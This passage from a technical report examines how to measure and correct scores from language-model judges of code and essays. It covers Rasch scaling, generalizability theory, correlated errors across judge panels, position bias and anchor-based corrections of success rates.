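Sachdeva and Boudol also built a scale from the models' ratings alone, using 5,990 comments. The two scales put the comments in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.916, but spaced the questions differently. To compare the spacing, they shifted one scale so that the sentiment question had the same difficulty on both. Dehumanization, violence and genocide were then much further apart on the models' scale, so a comment had to be more hateful for the models to agree with the most serious descriptions.

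Spacing matters when a cut-off has a specific meaning. Suppose a website removes every comment hateful enough for a typical rater to call it dehumanizing. The website would remove fewer comments under the models' scale, even though the two scales rank the comments almost identically. The same could happen if a project blocked every patch that a typical reviewer would call unsafe.

Human anchoring also requires precise human scores, because the fit treats them as exact. On the five-point scale used earlier, one score estimates a patch's quality with a standard error of about 1.2 logits. It would take 200 independent scores to reduce that to 0.08, and three would reduce it to 0.7. Few projects have more than three reviewers for a patch, so some of a judge's apparent error would come from error in the human scores.

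### Separate fits and the cases that are hard to judge

Cong and colleagues fitted the Rasch model separately to ratings from 17 language-model judges and from eight people, three experts and five crowd workers. Both groups scored 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. The judges were small open-weight models with 0.8 to 14 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the larger models that usually grade code.

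Cong and colleagues compared how good each summary was with how hard it was to judge, which they measured by how far the raters' scores on a criterion were from their expected values.

| Groups compared | Correlation on quality | Correlation on hardness |
|---|---|---|
| All people and all judges | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| All people and the seven largest judges | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Experts and the seven largest judges | 0.69 | 0.09 |

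The experts and the larger judges agreed fairly well on which summaries were good, but their views on which were hard were almost uncorrelated. A joint fit gave a similar correlation on hardness, 0.10, so the separate scales do not explain the low correlation.

Noise probably accounts for part of this result, because it weakens any correlation and an average residual from at most eight people per summary is a rough measure. If half the variation in each group's hardness values were noise, a perfect correlation would appear as 0.5. Noise would have to be far greater than that to reduce a perfect correlation to 0.09, but the true correlation could still be moderate.

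The difference matters for teams that use judges' disagreement to decide which cases to send to a person. With each group's median as the cut-off for a hard case, about 47% of the cases that were hard for the judges were easy for people, so a human reviewer could have settled many of them without much trouble. But about as many cases were easy for the judges and hard for people, and this rule would leave those to the judges. The judges may have been right about them, or they may all have missed the same difficulty. Hardness measures disagreement within a group, so it can't show which.

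Cong and colleagues tried to predict which cases are hard for model judges and easy for people, using features such as the wording, the length of the article and the number of digits in the summary. The prediction reached an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is guessing, and was less accurate on articles absent from the training data. This is too weak to decide which cases a person should see.

The criterion was a better guide to dividing cases between people and model judges. Consistency with the source article was much harder than coherence for the judges, but people found 51% of cases hard on consistency and 57% on coherence. A team could therefore have people check consistency with the source and leave coherence to the judges. For code, the closest parallel to consistency is checking a patch against the issue and the surrounding code, but nobody has tested whether the same division would help.

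### Correcting the human scores

A scale based on human scores is only as accurate as those scores. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) points out that testing companies train and monitor large pools of career raters, while AI developers often hire crowd workers or experts for short projects. In these projects, a few biased raters can have a large effect on the results.

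One study reanalyzed scores that OpenAI had collected to compare 19 sources of news summaries, most of them language models. Fifteen trained raters had scored the summaries from 1 to 7 on four criteria. Agreement between raters who scored the same summary was low to moderate (weighted kappa 0.31 to 0.50). A Rasch model estimated each rater's severity and their thresholds between adjacent scores. Three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters also strongly favored the middle of the scale.

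Among the language models, T5, which had learned from human-written summaries, had the highest raw average. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the human-written reference summaries. The rater with strong central tendency had scored one of those two models, which helps explain that model's low raw average.

The new ranking is uncertain. A version of the Rasch model that included the system as a facet could not produce estimates, so Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted the model to each system separately. Each fit has its own zero, and comparisons between systems are valid only if those zeros are equivalent. Many summaries also had only one rater. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish describe the work as a proof of concept, and it provides stronger evidence that rater effects can change a ranking than that the corrected ranking is right.

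### Developers disagree about patches

Human code reviewers also disagree, and much of their disagreement comes from applying different standards. In Shi and colleagues' first experiment, the three Google developers had an agreement of only 0.31 when each used their own rubrics. They then graded the same patches again with a colleague's rubrics.

| Comparison | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|
| Two developers, each using their own rubric | 0.19 to 0.39 |
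| One developer, using their own rubric and then a colleague's | 0.35 to 0.49 |
| Two developers using the same rubric | 0.53 to 0.84 |

Each developer's ratings under different rubrics disagreed almost as much as ratings from different developers. Developers disagreed about the root cause of a bug, whether to tolerate unnecessary changes, and how much weight to give qualities other than correct behavior. They also sometimes misunderstood the code. These differences concern which patches are valid, so adjusting for each developer's severity would not remove them.

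Raters who share a rubric can still disagree. In a second experiment, three raters used carefully edited rubrics to judge 115 patches and disagreed on 34. A rater had overlooked a requirement in 15 of those cases, the raters differed over unnecessary changes in nine, the rubric was ambiguous in eight, and only two disputes were about whether the code worked.

The judge in that experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, made most of its wrong acceptances on patches the raters had initially disagreed about. After discussion, the raters classified 71 patches as invalid. The judge's false acceptance rate was 56% on the 25 they had initially disputed (14 patches) and 17% on the 46 they had agreed on from the start (8 patches).

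People and the judge therefore had trouble with many of the same patches, which seems to conflict with the summary results. The rubric may explain the difference, because everyone here checked the same written requirements, and an ambiguous one could mislead both people and the judge. The two studies also used different measures, since Shi and colleagues counted the judge's errors against a human verdict, while Cong and colleagues measured disagreement among judges. The human verdict is less certain for disputed patches, so some of the 14 acceptances may have been defensible.

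When a team already has two reviewers per patch, a disagreement between them is a good reason not to let a judge decide. But such disagreements don't help the team choose which patches need a reviewer in the first place.

### What developers and judges value in code

*Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (ICML 2026) also fits people and judges separately, but it uses a regression instead of a Rasch model because its data are choices between two pieces of code. The study covers code completions, edits to existing code, and chat answers, with about 500 developer choices in each setting. Thirteen judges chose between the same pairs.

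A language model compared the two options on each rubric item *i*, giving a value *s* of −1 if option A did better, 1 if option B did, and 0 if they were equal. The regression then estimated how much each item counted toward the choice. Leaving out a constant,

log(P(B) / P(A)) = Σ βᵢsᵢ

P(B) is the probability of choosing option B. Each judge has its own set of weights β, and the developers share one. In the study's terms, a judge overvalues an item if its weight for that item is higher than the developers'.

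Across the three settings, eight items showed significant differences. For completions, judges gave too much weight to whether the code did its job and too little to clarity. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they overvalued explanations and undervalued details specific to the user's problem.

The size of these differences is harder to interpret than their direction, because the weights also reflect how consistently a rater chooses. Suppose developers have a weight of 1 for both clarity and function, while a judge with the same priorities but fewer random choices has a weight of 2 for both. The judge would appear to overvalue both. Consistency alone can't explain why the judges' weights for completions were too high on function and too low on clarity, so at least that difference in priorities is probably real.

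Developers also disagree with one another. The study compared the original developer's choice with the majority choice of annotators on 30 of the pairs in each setting. The table shows this result alongside that of the best judge, counting only verdicts that stayed the same when the two options were swapped.

| Agreement with the developer's choice | Completions | Edits | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
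| Best judge | 68% | 56% | 67% |
| Majority of annotators | 83% | 67% | 70% |

Completions are probably the only setting where the annotators' lead is larger than chance would produce, since each setting had only 30 pairs. On edits, the majority of annotators disagreed with the developer's choice a third of the time, so even a judge that perfectly matched typical human taste would seem to make many mistakes.

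Matching developers' preferences isn't always desirable. A developer choosing between two completions may not run either one, and clear code can be wrong. If the aim is to keep faulty patches out of a project, a judge that gives more weight to function than developers do may be better. The study can't show whether it is, because it has no test results for the options.

### The missing study on code

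No published study appears to have fitted a many-facet Rasch model to people and language models grading the same code. In one of the two closest studies, *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026), three instructors and four models graded 1,200 exam answers, each one or two short commands. The best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro with a detailed rubric, had an intraclass correlation of 0.888 with the human grades (1 is perfect agreement) and an average difference from them close to zero. Agreement fell as the commands became more complex. All the raters graded the same answers, so the data would suit a Rasch model fitted to people and models together, but the study measures agreement without estimating rater severity in logits.

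Shin, Li and colleagues fit a many-facet model to two experts' ratings of 249 chatbot replies to students on a C++ course (*A Psychometric Framework for Context-Conditional Evaluation of LLM Tutoring in Programming Education*). The two experts hardly differed in severity, and the hardest criteria for the chatbot to meet were identifying and locating the student's mistake. No language model served as a rater, and the experts graded advice about code rather than the code itself.

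A study that filled the gap could be fairly small. For example:

- Three coding agents each attempt the same 20 issues. The issues are chosen so that about half of the 60 patches pass a thorough set of tests and half fail.
- Four developers review 30 patches each. Every possible pair of developers shares ten patches, so each patch has two human reviewers.
- Four judges from different model families grade all 60 patches in new conversations, without knowing who wrote them.
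- Everyone uses the same rubric for a given issue and scores correctness, scope and readability separately from 1 to 5.

This requires 120 human reviews. At 20 minutes each, every developer would spend ten hours.

On the five-point scale used earlier, a score near the middle has a variance of about 0.72, so a severity estimate from N scores has a standard error of about 1 / √(0.72N). For a single criterion, that is 0.15 logits for a judge with 60 scores and 0.11 for the four developers' combined 120. The standard error of the difference is √(0.15² + 0.11²), or 0.19. The study would have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a logit, or roughly a third of a point on the scale, between one judge and the developers. These figures are slightly optimistic because the patches' quality also has to be estimated.

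The researchers could then fit the same scores in all three ways and compare the correctness scales with the test results. If the human-anchored scale separated passing patches from failing ones better than a scale built from the judges alone, that would support using developers as the standard. If the judges' scale did better, developers' scores would be a poor anchor for correctness, though they might still be the best available for readability. The researchers could also check whether the judges differ from the developers by more than the developers differ from one another.

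It would be too small to answer some other questions about judges. With 30 failing patches, a false acceptance rate of 50% has a standard error of nine percentage points, and each agent would contribute only about ten failures, too few to measure bias toward a particular author. Sixty scores per judge on each criterion are also too few to estimate separate thresholds, since many judges would use some scores fewer than ten times. More patches would help with both problems, but finding out whether these four developers are typical would require more reviewers.

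## Repeated scoring, panels and errors that all judges share

Scores from language models are cheap, so a team can run the same judge again or add other judges. The team can predict how much each option would help by using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and two colleagues introduced in 1963.

An analyst first splits the variance of existing scores into parts:

- Work: some pieces are better than others.
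- Judge: some judges are stricter than others.
- Judge-by-work: a judge scores a particular piece higher or lower than its general severity would predict.
- Repetition: the same judge gives the same piece a different score the next time.

The analyst then uses these parts to predict the error for any number of judges and repeats. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) did this for seven models and two people who scored students' writing. Sunkavalli later applied it to the 977 Portuguese essays, which 12 judges had each scored three times:

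| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essay | 13,716 | 56.7% |
| Judge | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge-by-essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Repetition | 1,877 | 7.8% |
| Essay topic | 836 | 3.5% |
| Judge-by-topic | 245 | 1.0% |

The essay and topic components reflect real differences between essays, and the other four are error. Having one judge score an essay again reduces only the repetition component. Adding judges reduces all four error components, provided the judges' errors are independent.

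| Scores for one essay | Calculation | Error variance, share of total | Typical error out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | 16.7 + 1.0 + 14.3 + 7.8 | 39.8% | 98 points |
| Three from one judge | 16.7 + 1.0 + 14.3 + 7.8/3 | 34.6% | 92 points |
| One from each of three judges | 39.8/3 | 13.3% | 57 points |

Even unlimited repeats from one judge would leave an error variance of 32.0%. If the aim is only to rank the essays and the same judges score all of them, severity no longer matters. The error variance is then 17.9% for three repeats and 7.7% for three judges.

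"Error" here means a score's distance from the average that all judges of this kind would give. That average may be wrong. Sunkavalli's 12 judges scored an average of 88 points below the human graders, and adding more judges like them would not close that gap.

### Consistent scores can be wrong

Repeats do make a judge more consistent. Sunkavalli measured consistency over *k* repeats as

φ = V(essay) / (V(essay) + V(repetition) / k)

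where V is the variance from each source. Nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80, a common standard, with a single score, and the other three needed two. But φ leaves out the judge and judge-by-essay components, so it can be high for an inaccurate judge. On three of the four sets of English essays, even the best judge's average of three scores was further from the human scores than the two trained raters were from each other. On Set 7, the typical distances were 3.5 and 1.9 points.

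*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that scored 20 responses twice and gave identical scores both times, so its reliability was 1.000. A useless judge that always repeated itself would get the same figure. The paper therefore varies the wording of the rubric, which different teams would phrase differently, instead of repeating the same prompt.

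Repetition error also depends on the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. Sunkavalli estimates that between 38% and 100% of the error came from this setting, depending on the judge. Stored responses can also hide the error. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, reports that 99.8% of repeated requests initially returned a stored copy of the first response, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

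When repeated scoring does help, the gains shrink as repeats are added. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) asked judges each question 50 times and found little improvement after about 20. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports that the choice of judge was usually the largest source of variance in its applications, while temperature and further repeats mattered much less. Each source's share of the variance could be different for code, but a team can estimate these shares by having several judges each score the same patches at least twice.

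### More tasks cannot replace more judges

A team comparing coding agents cares about each agent's average over many tasks. More tasks reduce the error from any one task, but they don't reduce a judge's tendency to favor a particular agent. With one judge and unlimited tasks, the reliability of the comparison can rise no higher than

V(agent) / (V(agent) + V(agent-by-judge))

Anand estimated this ceiling from 350,000 judgments of language models' answers to general prompts. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions, the ceiling was 0.60 with a pool of nine judges, one of them deliberately weak, and 0.80 with the six current ones. A ceiling of 0.60 means the agent-by-judge variance is two-thirds of the agent variance. If the judges' preferences were independent, a second judge would raise it to 0.75 and a third to 0.82.

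Favoritism that all the judges share would instead raise Anand's reliability figure while making the comparison less accurate. Li's three judges, for example, were all more lenient toward the failures of stronger agents, and Anand's formula would count such leniency as a real difference between agents.

### Averaging different models

Apollo Research compared repeated scoring with panels on coding sessions and found that averaging scores from different models consistently beat asking the same model again. Repeats mainly helped the smaller models, and even for those, a second call to a different model was almost always better.

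The best single judge, GPT-5.5, missed the reference score by an average of 0.90 points on the ten-point scale. Adding Claude Opus 4.8 lowered this to 0.85, and adding Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered it to 0.82. Apollo picked the best combinations and measured them on the same sessions, so the gains on new sessions would probably be smaller.

Three independent judges would have improved much more than this, but Apollo's judges were not independent. The correlation between two judges' residuals (the difference between the reference score and the judge's score) was as high as 0.78 within the Claude family and 0.76 between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. The Gemini models showed no comparable family pattern. Mistakes in the reference scores inflate these correlations, because the same mistake enters every judge's residual. But these mistakes affect all pairs of judges, so they don't easily explain why the Claude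 and GPT families stand out.

The formula used earlier for errors on several criteria, σ²[1 + (K − 1)r] / K, also gives the error variance for the average of K judges. For three judges:

- With r = 0, the variance is σ²/3, or 0.33σ².
- With r = 0.75, it is σ²(1 + 1.5)/3, or 0.83σ².

If each judge's typical error is one point, the average of three judges has a typical error of 0.58 points when their errors are independent and 0.91 points when each pair of judges has an error correlation of 0.75. At that correlation, three-quarters of the error variance is common to all the judges. Averaging reduces only the remaining quarter, so adding judges cannot bring the variance below 0.75σ², where σ² is the error variance of a single judge.

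Dividing σ² by the variance of the average gives the number of independent judges that a panel is worth:

| Error correlation | Three judges | Nine judges | Unlimited judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | No limit |
| 0.21 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.39 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The three middle values come from actual panels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open-weight models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* found 0.39 in its nine-model panel. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, so their errors were not independent even though the models came from three different companies. Those three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

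Mixing strong and weak models made the judges' errors less correlated. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the panel's effective size from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges. However, the weaker judges also made more errors, and the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong models alone.

### Judges that fail on the same cases

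Judges with different designs can still make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this with Jev, a model that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. The study took 84 of Jev's most confident errors on essays, dialogue and chatbot answers and checked how three ordinary language models had judged the same cases. The language models gave the same wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about half if the errors had been independent.

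Some of those errors may be mistakes in the human labels. Several people had rated the work in 72 of the 84 cases, and they disagreed in 62 of those. Taking a panel's median verdict never produced a statistically significant improvement over its best judge.

Unanimous verdicts are also weaker evidence than they seem. When all nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, measured against the majority of 100 people. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors from 0.39 to 0.46.

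There is less evidence for code. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 code samples. All five found something in 55 samples, and none found anything in 19. The models largely caught the same bugs, so combining two models' findings mostly added false alarms.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found less overlap. The model that wrote about 600 lines of code and a different model each reviewed the code once. They raised 17 issues in total, and only four appeared in both reviews. Nobody checked which issues were real, so the two models may have found different bugs or raised different false alarms.

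Models also make similar mistakes when they write code. Twelve models in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) wrote programs for 224 problems, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. Taking the majority answer from several programs gained less than half of what it would have if the programs had failed independently. A judge that checks a patch by writing its own solution may therefore make the same mistake that the patch contains.

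### Standard errors that are too small

With three judges whose errors correlate at 0.75, a Rasch analysis that assumes independent errors would give a standard error of 0.58σ when the real one is 0.91σ. Its 95% intervals would contain the right value about 78% of the time. With nine such judges, coverage falls to 54%, because the calculated standard error keeps shrinking while the real one barely changes.

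*Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows how this can change a conclusion. It compared better and worse answers in samples of 100 pairs, with ten judges voting on each pair. One test treated all 1,000 votes as independent, and the other treated each pair as a single observation. In 28% of the samples from one category of questions, the first test found a significant difference and the second did not. This happened in at most 2% of the samples from two other categories, so the effect depends on the task.

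The simple remedy is to count patches instead of votes. If nine judges each grade 100 patches, the analyst has 100 observations, not 900. This gives a more accurate standard error for a comparison of two agents, but it does not correct an error that favors one agent on every patch.

### A flaw that every judge misses

As in the earlier example of an overlooked security hole, the Rasch model attributes an error that all the judges share to the quality of the patch. If b is the size of that error in logits, the formula becomes

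log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = (θ + b) − δ − α − τₖ

The scores depend only on the sum θ + b, so that sum is all the model can estimate.

The table shows the expected scores from three judges of known severity, on the earlier five-point scale and a criterion of difficulty 0. The sound patch has a quality of 1. A security hole lowers the faulty patch's quality to −1, so a judge that misses the hole overrates the patch by 2 logits.

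| Patch | Judge of severity −1 | Judge of severity 0 | Judge of severity 1 | Estimated quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Faulty, all judges notice | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | −1 |
| Faulty, no judge notices | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Faulty, only the middle judge notices | 4.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 |

The first and third rows are identical, and the model fits both perfectly. More scores would only make the wrong estimate look more precise. Going from one score per judge to ten would reduce the reported standard error from about 0.73 to 0.23 logits, but the estimate would still be centered on 1.

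In the last row, the model does detect a problem but attributes it to the wrong judge. The judge that noticed the hole is 0.9 points below its expected score, while the other two are 0.4 and 0.5 above theirs. If this happened often, the judge best at finding flaws would have the worst fit on the panel. An analyst who removed it would improve the fit but lose the only judge that could detect such flaws.

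An error shared by one model family is easier to detect than one shared by all judges. If three Claude judges overrate a patch and three GPT judges do not, the residuals will differ by family. As with the judge-by-author terms, the scores alone won't show which family is right.

More elaborate ways of combining votes face the same obstacle. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* tried the Dawid–Skene method, which estimates the right answers and each judge's error rates from the votes alone. On the main dataset it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. Weighting the judges by their known accuracy raised the majority vote's accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

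Evidence from outside the panel helps only if it doesn't share the panel's errors. Tests written by another language model may share them. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites research in which such tests focused on the kinds of mistakes models make and neglected those people make. If the coding agent, the judge and the test writer all overlook the same input, a patch that mishandles it can pass every check.

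Estimating the effective number of judges also requires reference outcomes. Without them, an analyst can see that the judges agree but cannot tell whether they agree because they are right.

### What swapped pairs can reveal

Some biases can be detected without a reference outcome. If a change to the prompt cannot affect the quality of the code, any systematic change in the verdict must come from the judge. Swapping the order of two patches is the clearest example. In Anand's data, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

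Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, build a statistical model around such swaps. Let d be how much better the judge thinks patch A is than patch B, and b its preference for whichever patch comes first. In slightly simplified notation, the logarithm of the odds of choosing A over B is

- d + b when A comes first
- d − b when B comes first

Half the sum of the log odds of choosing A in the two orders gives d, the judge's preference for A without position bias. Half the difference gives b, the position bias. Suppose a judge chooses A 88% of the time when A is first and 50% when A is second. The log odds are 2 and 0, so d and b are both 1. Without position bias, the judge would choose A 73% of the time.

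If the patches are shown only in the first order, the 88% could mean that A is much better (d = 2, b = 0) or that the patches are equally good and the judge is strongly biased toward whichever comes first (d = 0, b = 2). Collecting more verdicts in the same order would not distinguish these explanations.

A judge normally returns a choice rather than a probability, so the method combines evidence from many pairs. It also allows ties, because forced choices cannot show how often two answers are equally good. In a simulation of 1,000 comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found almost no position bias in a judge designed to have none. For a judge designed to favor the first answer, their estimate implied that it would pick the first of two equally good answers about 94% of the time, excluding ties.

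They also applied the model to news summaries that eight people and GPT-4o mini had judged, and it detected a position effect in GPT-4o mini's judgments. The uncertainty it assigned to each comparison correlated at 0.40 with how much the people disagreed. This uncertainty could help a team choose cases for human review, but Zhang and colleagues have not yet tested that use.

*BayesJudge* models only the position bias of language-model judges, and it assumes that each judge's position bias stays the same from one pair to the next. Other harmless changes can expose other biases. Moon and colleagues, for example, added comments to programs. However, each test reveals only the bias it targets. If a judge misses a security hole in patch A whichever patch comes first, the estimate of b remains correct, but the estimate of d is too high by the same amount each time.

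## Correcting scores with anchors, and whether the correction lasts

The many-facet Rasch model corrects a judge toward the average of its panel. Correcting the judge toward an outside standard requires anchors, which are pieces of work with trusted scores. For code, an anchor could be a patch that several developers have graded carefully. The judge also grades the anchors, and the gap between its scores and the trusted ones gives the correction for patches that only the judge has graded.

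### Adding an offset or fitting a line

The simplest correction shifts every score by the judge's average error. In the invented example near the beginning, Judge A scored every patch two points too low, so adding two points corrects all its scores.

An offset does nothing for Judge B, which kept its correctness scores between 5 and 7. Its average was already right, at 5.75. A line can stretch the scores back out:

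corrected score = a + b × judge's score

Least squares finds the a and b that minimize the sum of squared errors on the anchors. The fitted b is 2.8 for Judge B but only 0.2 for Judge C, whose correctness scores depended partly on readability.

| Patch | Trusted correctness score | Judge B | Judge B, corrected | Judge C | Judge C, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 7 | 9.3 | 5 | 5.5 |
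| 2 | 7 | 6 | 6.5 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.6 | 8 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.6 | 3 | 5.1 |

The line corrects most of Judge B's error. It pulls all of Judge C's scores toward the average because they predict correctness poorly. Judge C gave both Patch 2 and Patch 3 an 8, so they remain tied under any correction based on the score alone.

Sunkavalli tested several corrections on the Portuguese essays, each time estimating a judge's correction from randomly chosen anchors and applying it to 400 other essays. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error on those essays, averaged over the 12 judges and 200 repetitions.

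| Correction | Anchors | Typical error out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 |
| Offset | 10 | 167 |
| Offset | 30 | 162 |
| Offset | 100 | 160 |
| Line | 100 | 154 |

Ten anchors give most of the improvement that an offset can provide. If the error that remains after a perfect offset is about 159 points, an offset estimated from ten anchors has a standard error of 159/√10, or about 50 points, and one estimated from 100 anchors has a standard error of about 16. Squared errors add, so the total error should be √(159² + 50²) = 167 points with ten anchors and √(159² + 16²) = 160 with 100, as Sunkavalli found. The line's further advantage of six points is too small to be sure of.

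These errors are still large. Sunkavalli's figures imply that the human scores have a standard deviation of about 180 points, so giving every essay the average human score would produce a typical error of about 180. The uncorrected judges did worse than that, and the best correction had an error of 154, only 26 points better. Some of that remaining error comes from errors in the human scores, because each essay had only one human score.

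Before correction, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays and wrongly passed 1% at the pass mark of 600. An offset estimated from 100 anchors changed these figures to 10% and 16%, so the judge still misclassified 26% of the essays. Fitting a line instead did no better. Sunkavalli concludes that none of the judges should make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted, even after correction. For code, the rise in wrong passes may matter more than the fall in wrong failures. Fully correcting a strict judge is likely to make it accept more faulty patches.

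### Matching the distributions

A third correction gives the judge's scores the same distribution as trusted human scores. It maps the judge's lowest 10% of scores to the lowest 10% of human scores, and so on up the scale. This can correct for a judge that uses the scale unevenly, which a linear correction cannot do.

In Sunkavalli's test, however, it left a typical error of 178 points, compared with 154 for the line. Sunkavalli attributes this to overfitting, but most of the gap would probably remain with unlimited anchors. If two sets of scores have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r, the expected squared errors are

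- 2(1 − r)s² when the distributions match
- (1 − r²)s² with the best line

When s is 180 and r is 0.515, the judges' average correlation with the human scores, the typical error is 177 points for matching and 154 for the line. Matching has the larger error because it gives the judge's scores the same spread as the human scores, even though much of the judge's variation is error. The line instead shrinks the judge's scores toward the average.

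The better correction therefore depends on its purpose. *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (Morandi, 2026) separates three aims: getting the average, the individual scores, or the distribution right. Giving every patch the average score gets the average exactly right but fails at the other two aims. Matching distributions suits a report on how many patches fall at each quality level, but not a decision about one patch.

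### Borrowing anchors from other rubrics

A team with a new rubric may have only five anchors, and a line fitted to so few is unreliable. Morandi describes a hierarchical Bayesian fit, which assumes that a judge's lines on different rubrics are similar. The fewer anchors a rubric has, the more its line depends on the judge's lines for other rubrics.

Suppose a judge's offsets on existing rubrics average 0.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On a new rubric, five anchors give an estimated offset of 1.5, with a standard error of 0.4. The weight on the anchor estimate is 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.4²), or 0.2, so the combined estimate is 0.5 + 0.2 × (1.5 − 0.5) = 0.7. With more anchors, the standard error would fall and the combined estimate would move toward the offset measured on the new rubric.

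The method also gives a range of plausible slopes. A slope near zero means the judge's scores barely track the trusted ones. Morandi advises investigating the prompt if there is more than a 5% chance that the slope is below 0.3.

Morandi's experiment used only one rubric, so it did not test borrowing across rubrics. Morandi treated GPT-4's scores for chatbot answers, on a scale from 1 to 5, as the trusted scores, and simulated a judge by lowering and distorting them and adding noise. With 100 anchors, a Bayesian linear model cut the average error from 0.74 to 0.36 points, and using 1,500 anchors did not reduce it further. A neural network, which can fit a curve, reached 0.34 with 100 anchors and 0.32 with 1,500. The simulated distortion included a curve that a straight line cannot fit, so part of the network's advantage came from the design of the simulation.

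The simulated judge's scores also correlated with the trusted scores at 0.90, compared with about 0.5 for the essay judges. With real judges, disagreement about individual pieces of work will probably matter more than whether the correction is a line or a curve.

### Correcting a success rate

When a judge only accepts or rejects, the figure a team usually wants to correct is the agent's success rate. Suppose the judge accepts a share *t* of good patches and a share *f* of bad ones, so *f* is the false acceptance rate. If the agent's success rate is *s*, the share of all its patches that the judge accepts is

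accepted = t × s + f × (1 − s)

Solving for *s* gives

s = (accepted − f) / (t − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges, with *t* and *f* estimated from anchors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation, which requires the denominator, *t* − *f* (Youden's index), to be nonzero. When it is zero, the judge accepts good and bad patches equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about success.

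Values of *t* and *f* measured on one version of the agent may not hold for the next. In the following invented case, the judge accepts bad patches from the new version more often, as the judges of patches did with stronger agents.

| | Old agent | New agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 62% | 2 points |
| Good patches the judge accepts | 90% | 90% | |
| Bad patches the judge accepts | 30% | 40% | |
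| Share of all patches accepted | 66% | 71% | 5 points |
| Corrected with the old agent's rates | 60% | 68.3% | 8.3 points |
| Corrected with each agent's own rates | 60% | 62% | 2 points |

If the judge had accepted 30% of both agents' bad patches, the raw gain would have been 1.2 points, and dividing it by Youden's index of 0.6 would have restored the true 2 points. But the judge accepts 40% of the new agent's bad patches, which make up 38% of that agent's patches. The extra 10 percentage points add 3.8 points to the raw gain, for a total of 5. The correction divides these 3.8 points by 0.6 too, which turns them into 6.3. In general, an old correction removes the shrinkage in a comparison but magnifies the effect of any change in the judge's error rates.

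### How the old correction performed on real agents

Li tried this correction on the 20 pairs of older and newer coding agents described earlier, using three judges. The average error in the estimated gain rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The correction made the estimate worse in 59 of the 60 comparisons. In 35% of them, the corrected success rate was below 0% or above 100%, so Li replaced it with the nearest possible value.

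Each judge's median Youden's index for these agents was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction typically multiplied errors by about three to five. Some of those errors were random. In simulations of a judge whose error rates were the same for every agent, the old correction made the average error 1.7 times as large. With the real judges, it made the average error 5.2 times as large, so random error explains only a small part of the failure.

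The increase in error varied by judge. On the incomplete data from Claude Opus 5.5, the average error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points. For customer-service agents, the old correction was worse than no correction in all 16 comparisons.

Similar failures occur outside agent evaluation. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. One judge's raw verdicts made Gemma look 12.7 points less accurate, and a correction that used the same *t* and *f* for both models increased that gap to 33.0 points. The 95% interval for the corrected difference ran from −49 to −19, which wrongly excluded any advantage for Gemma.

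Measuring *t* and *f* separately for each model removed the false certainty but gave an interval from −64 to +53, which is too wide to be useful. Separate measurement is not enough when a judge is this poor. Youden's index was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, so the correction multiplied small sampling errors by about 11.

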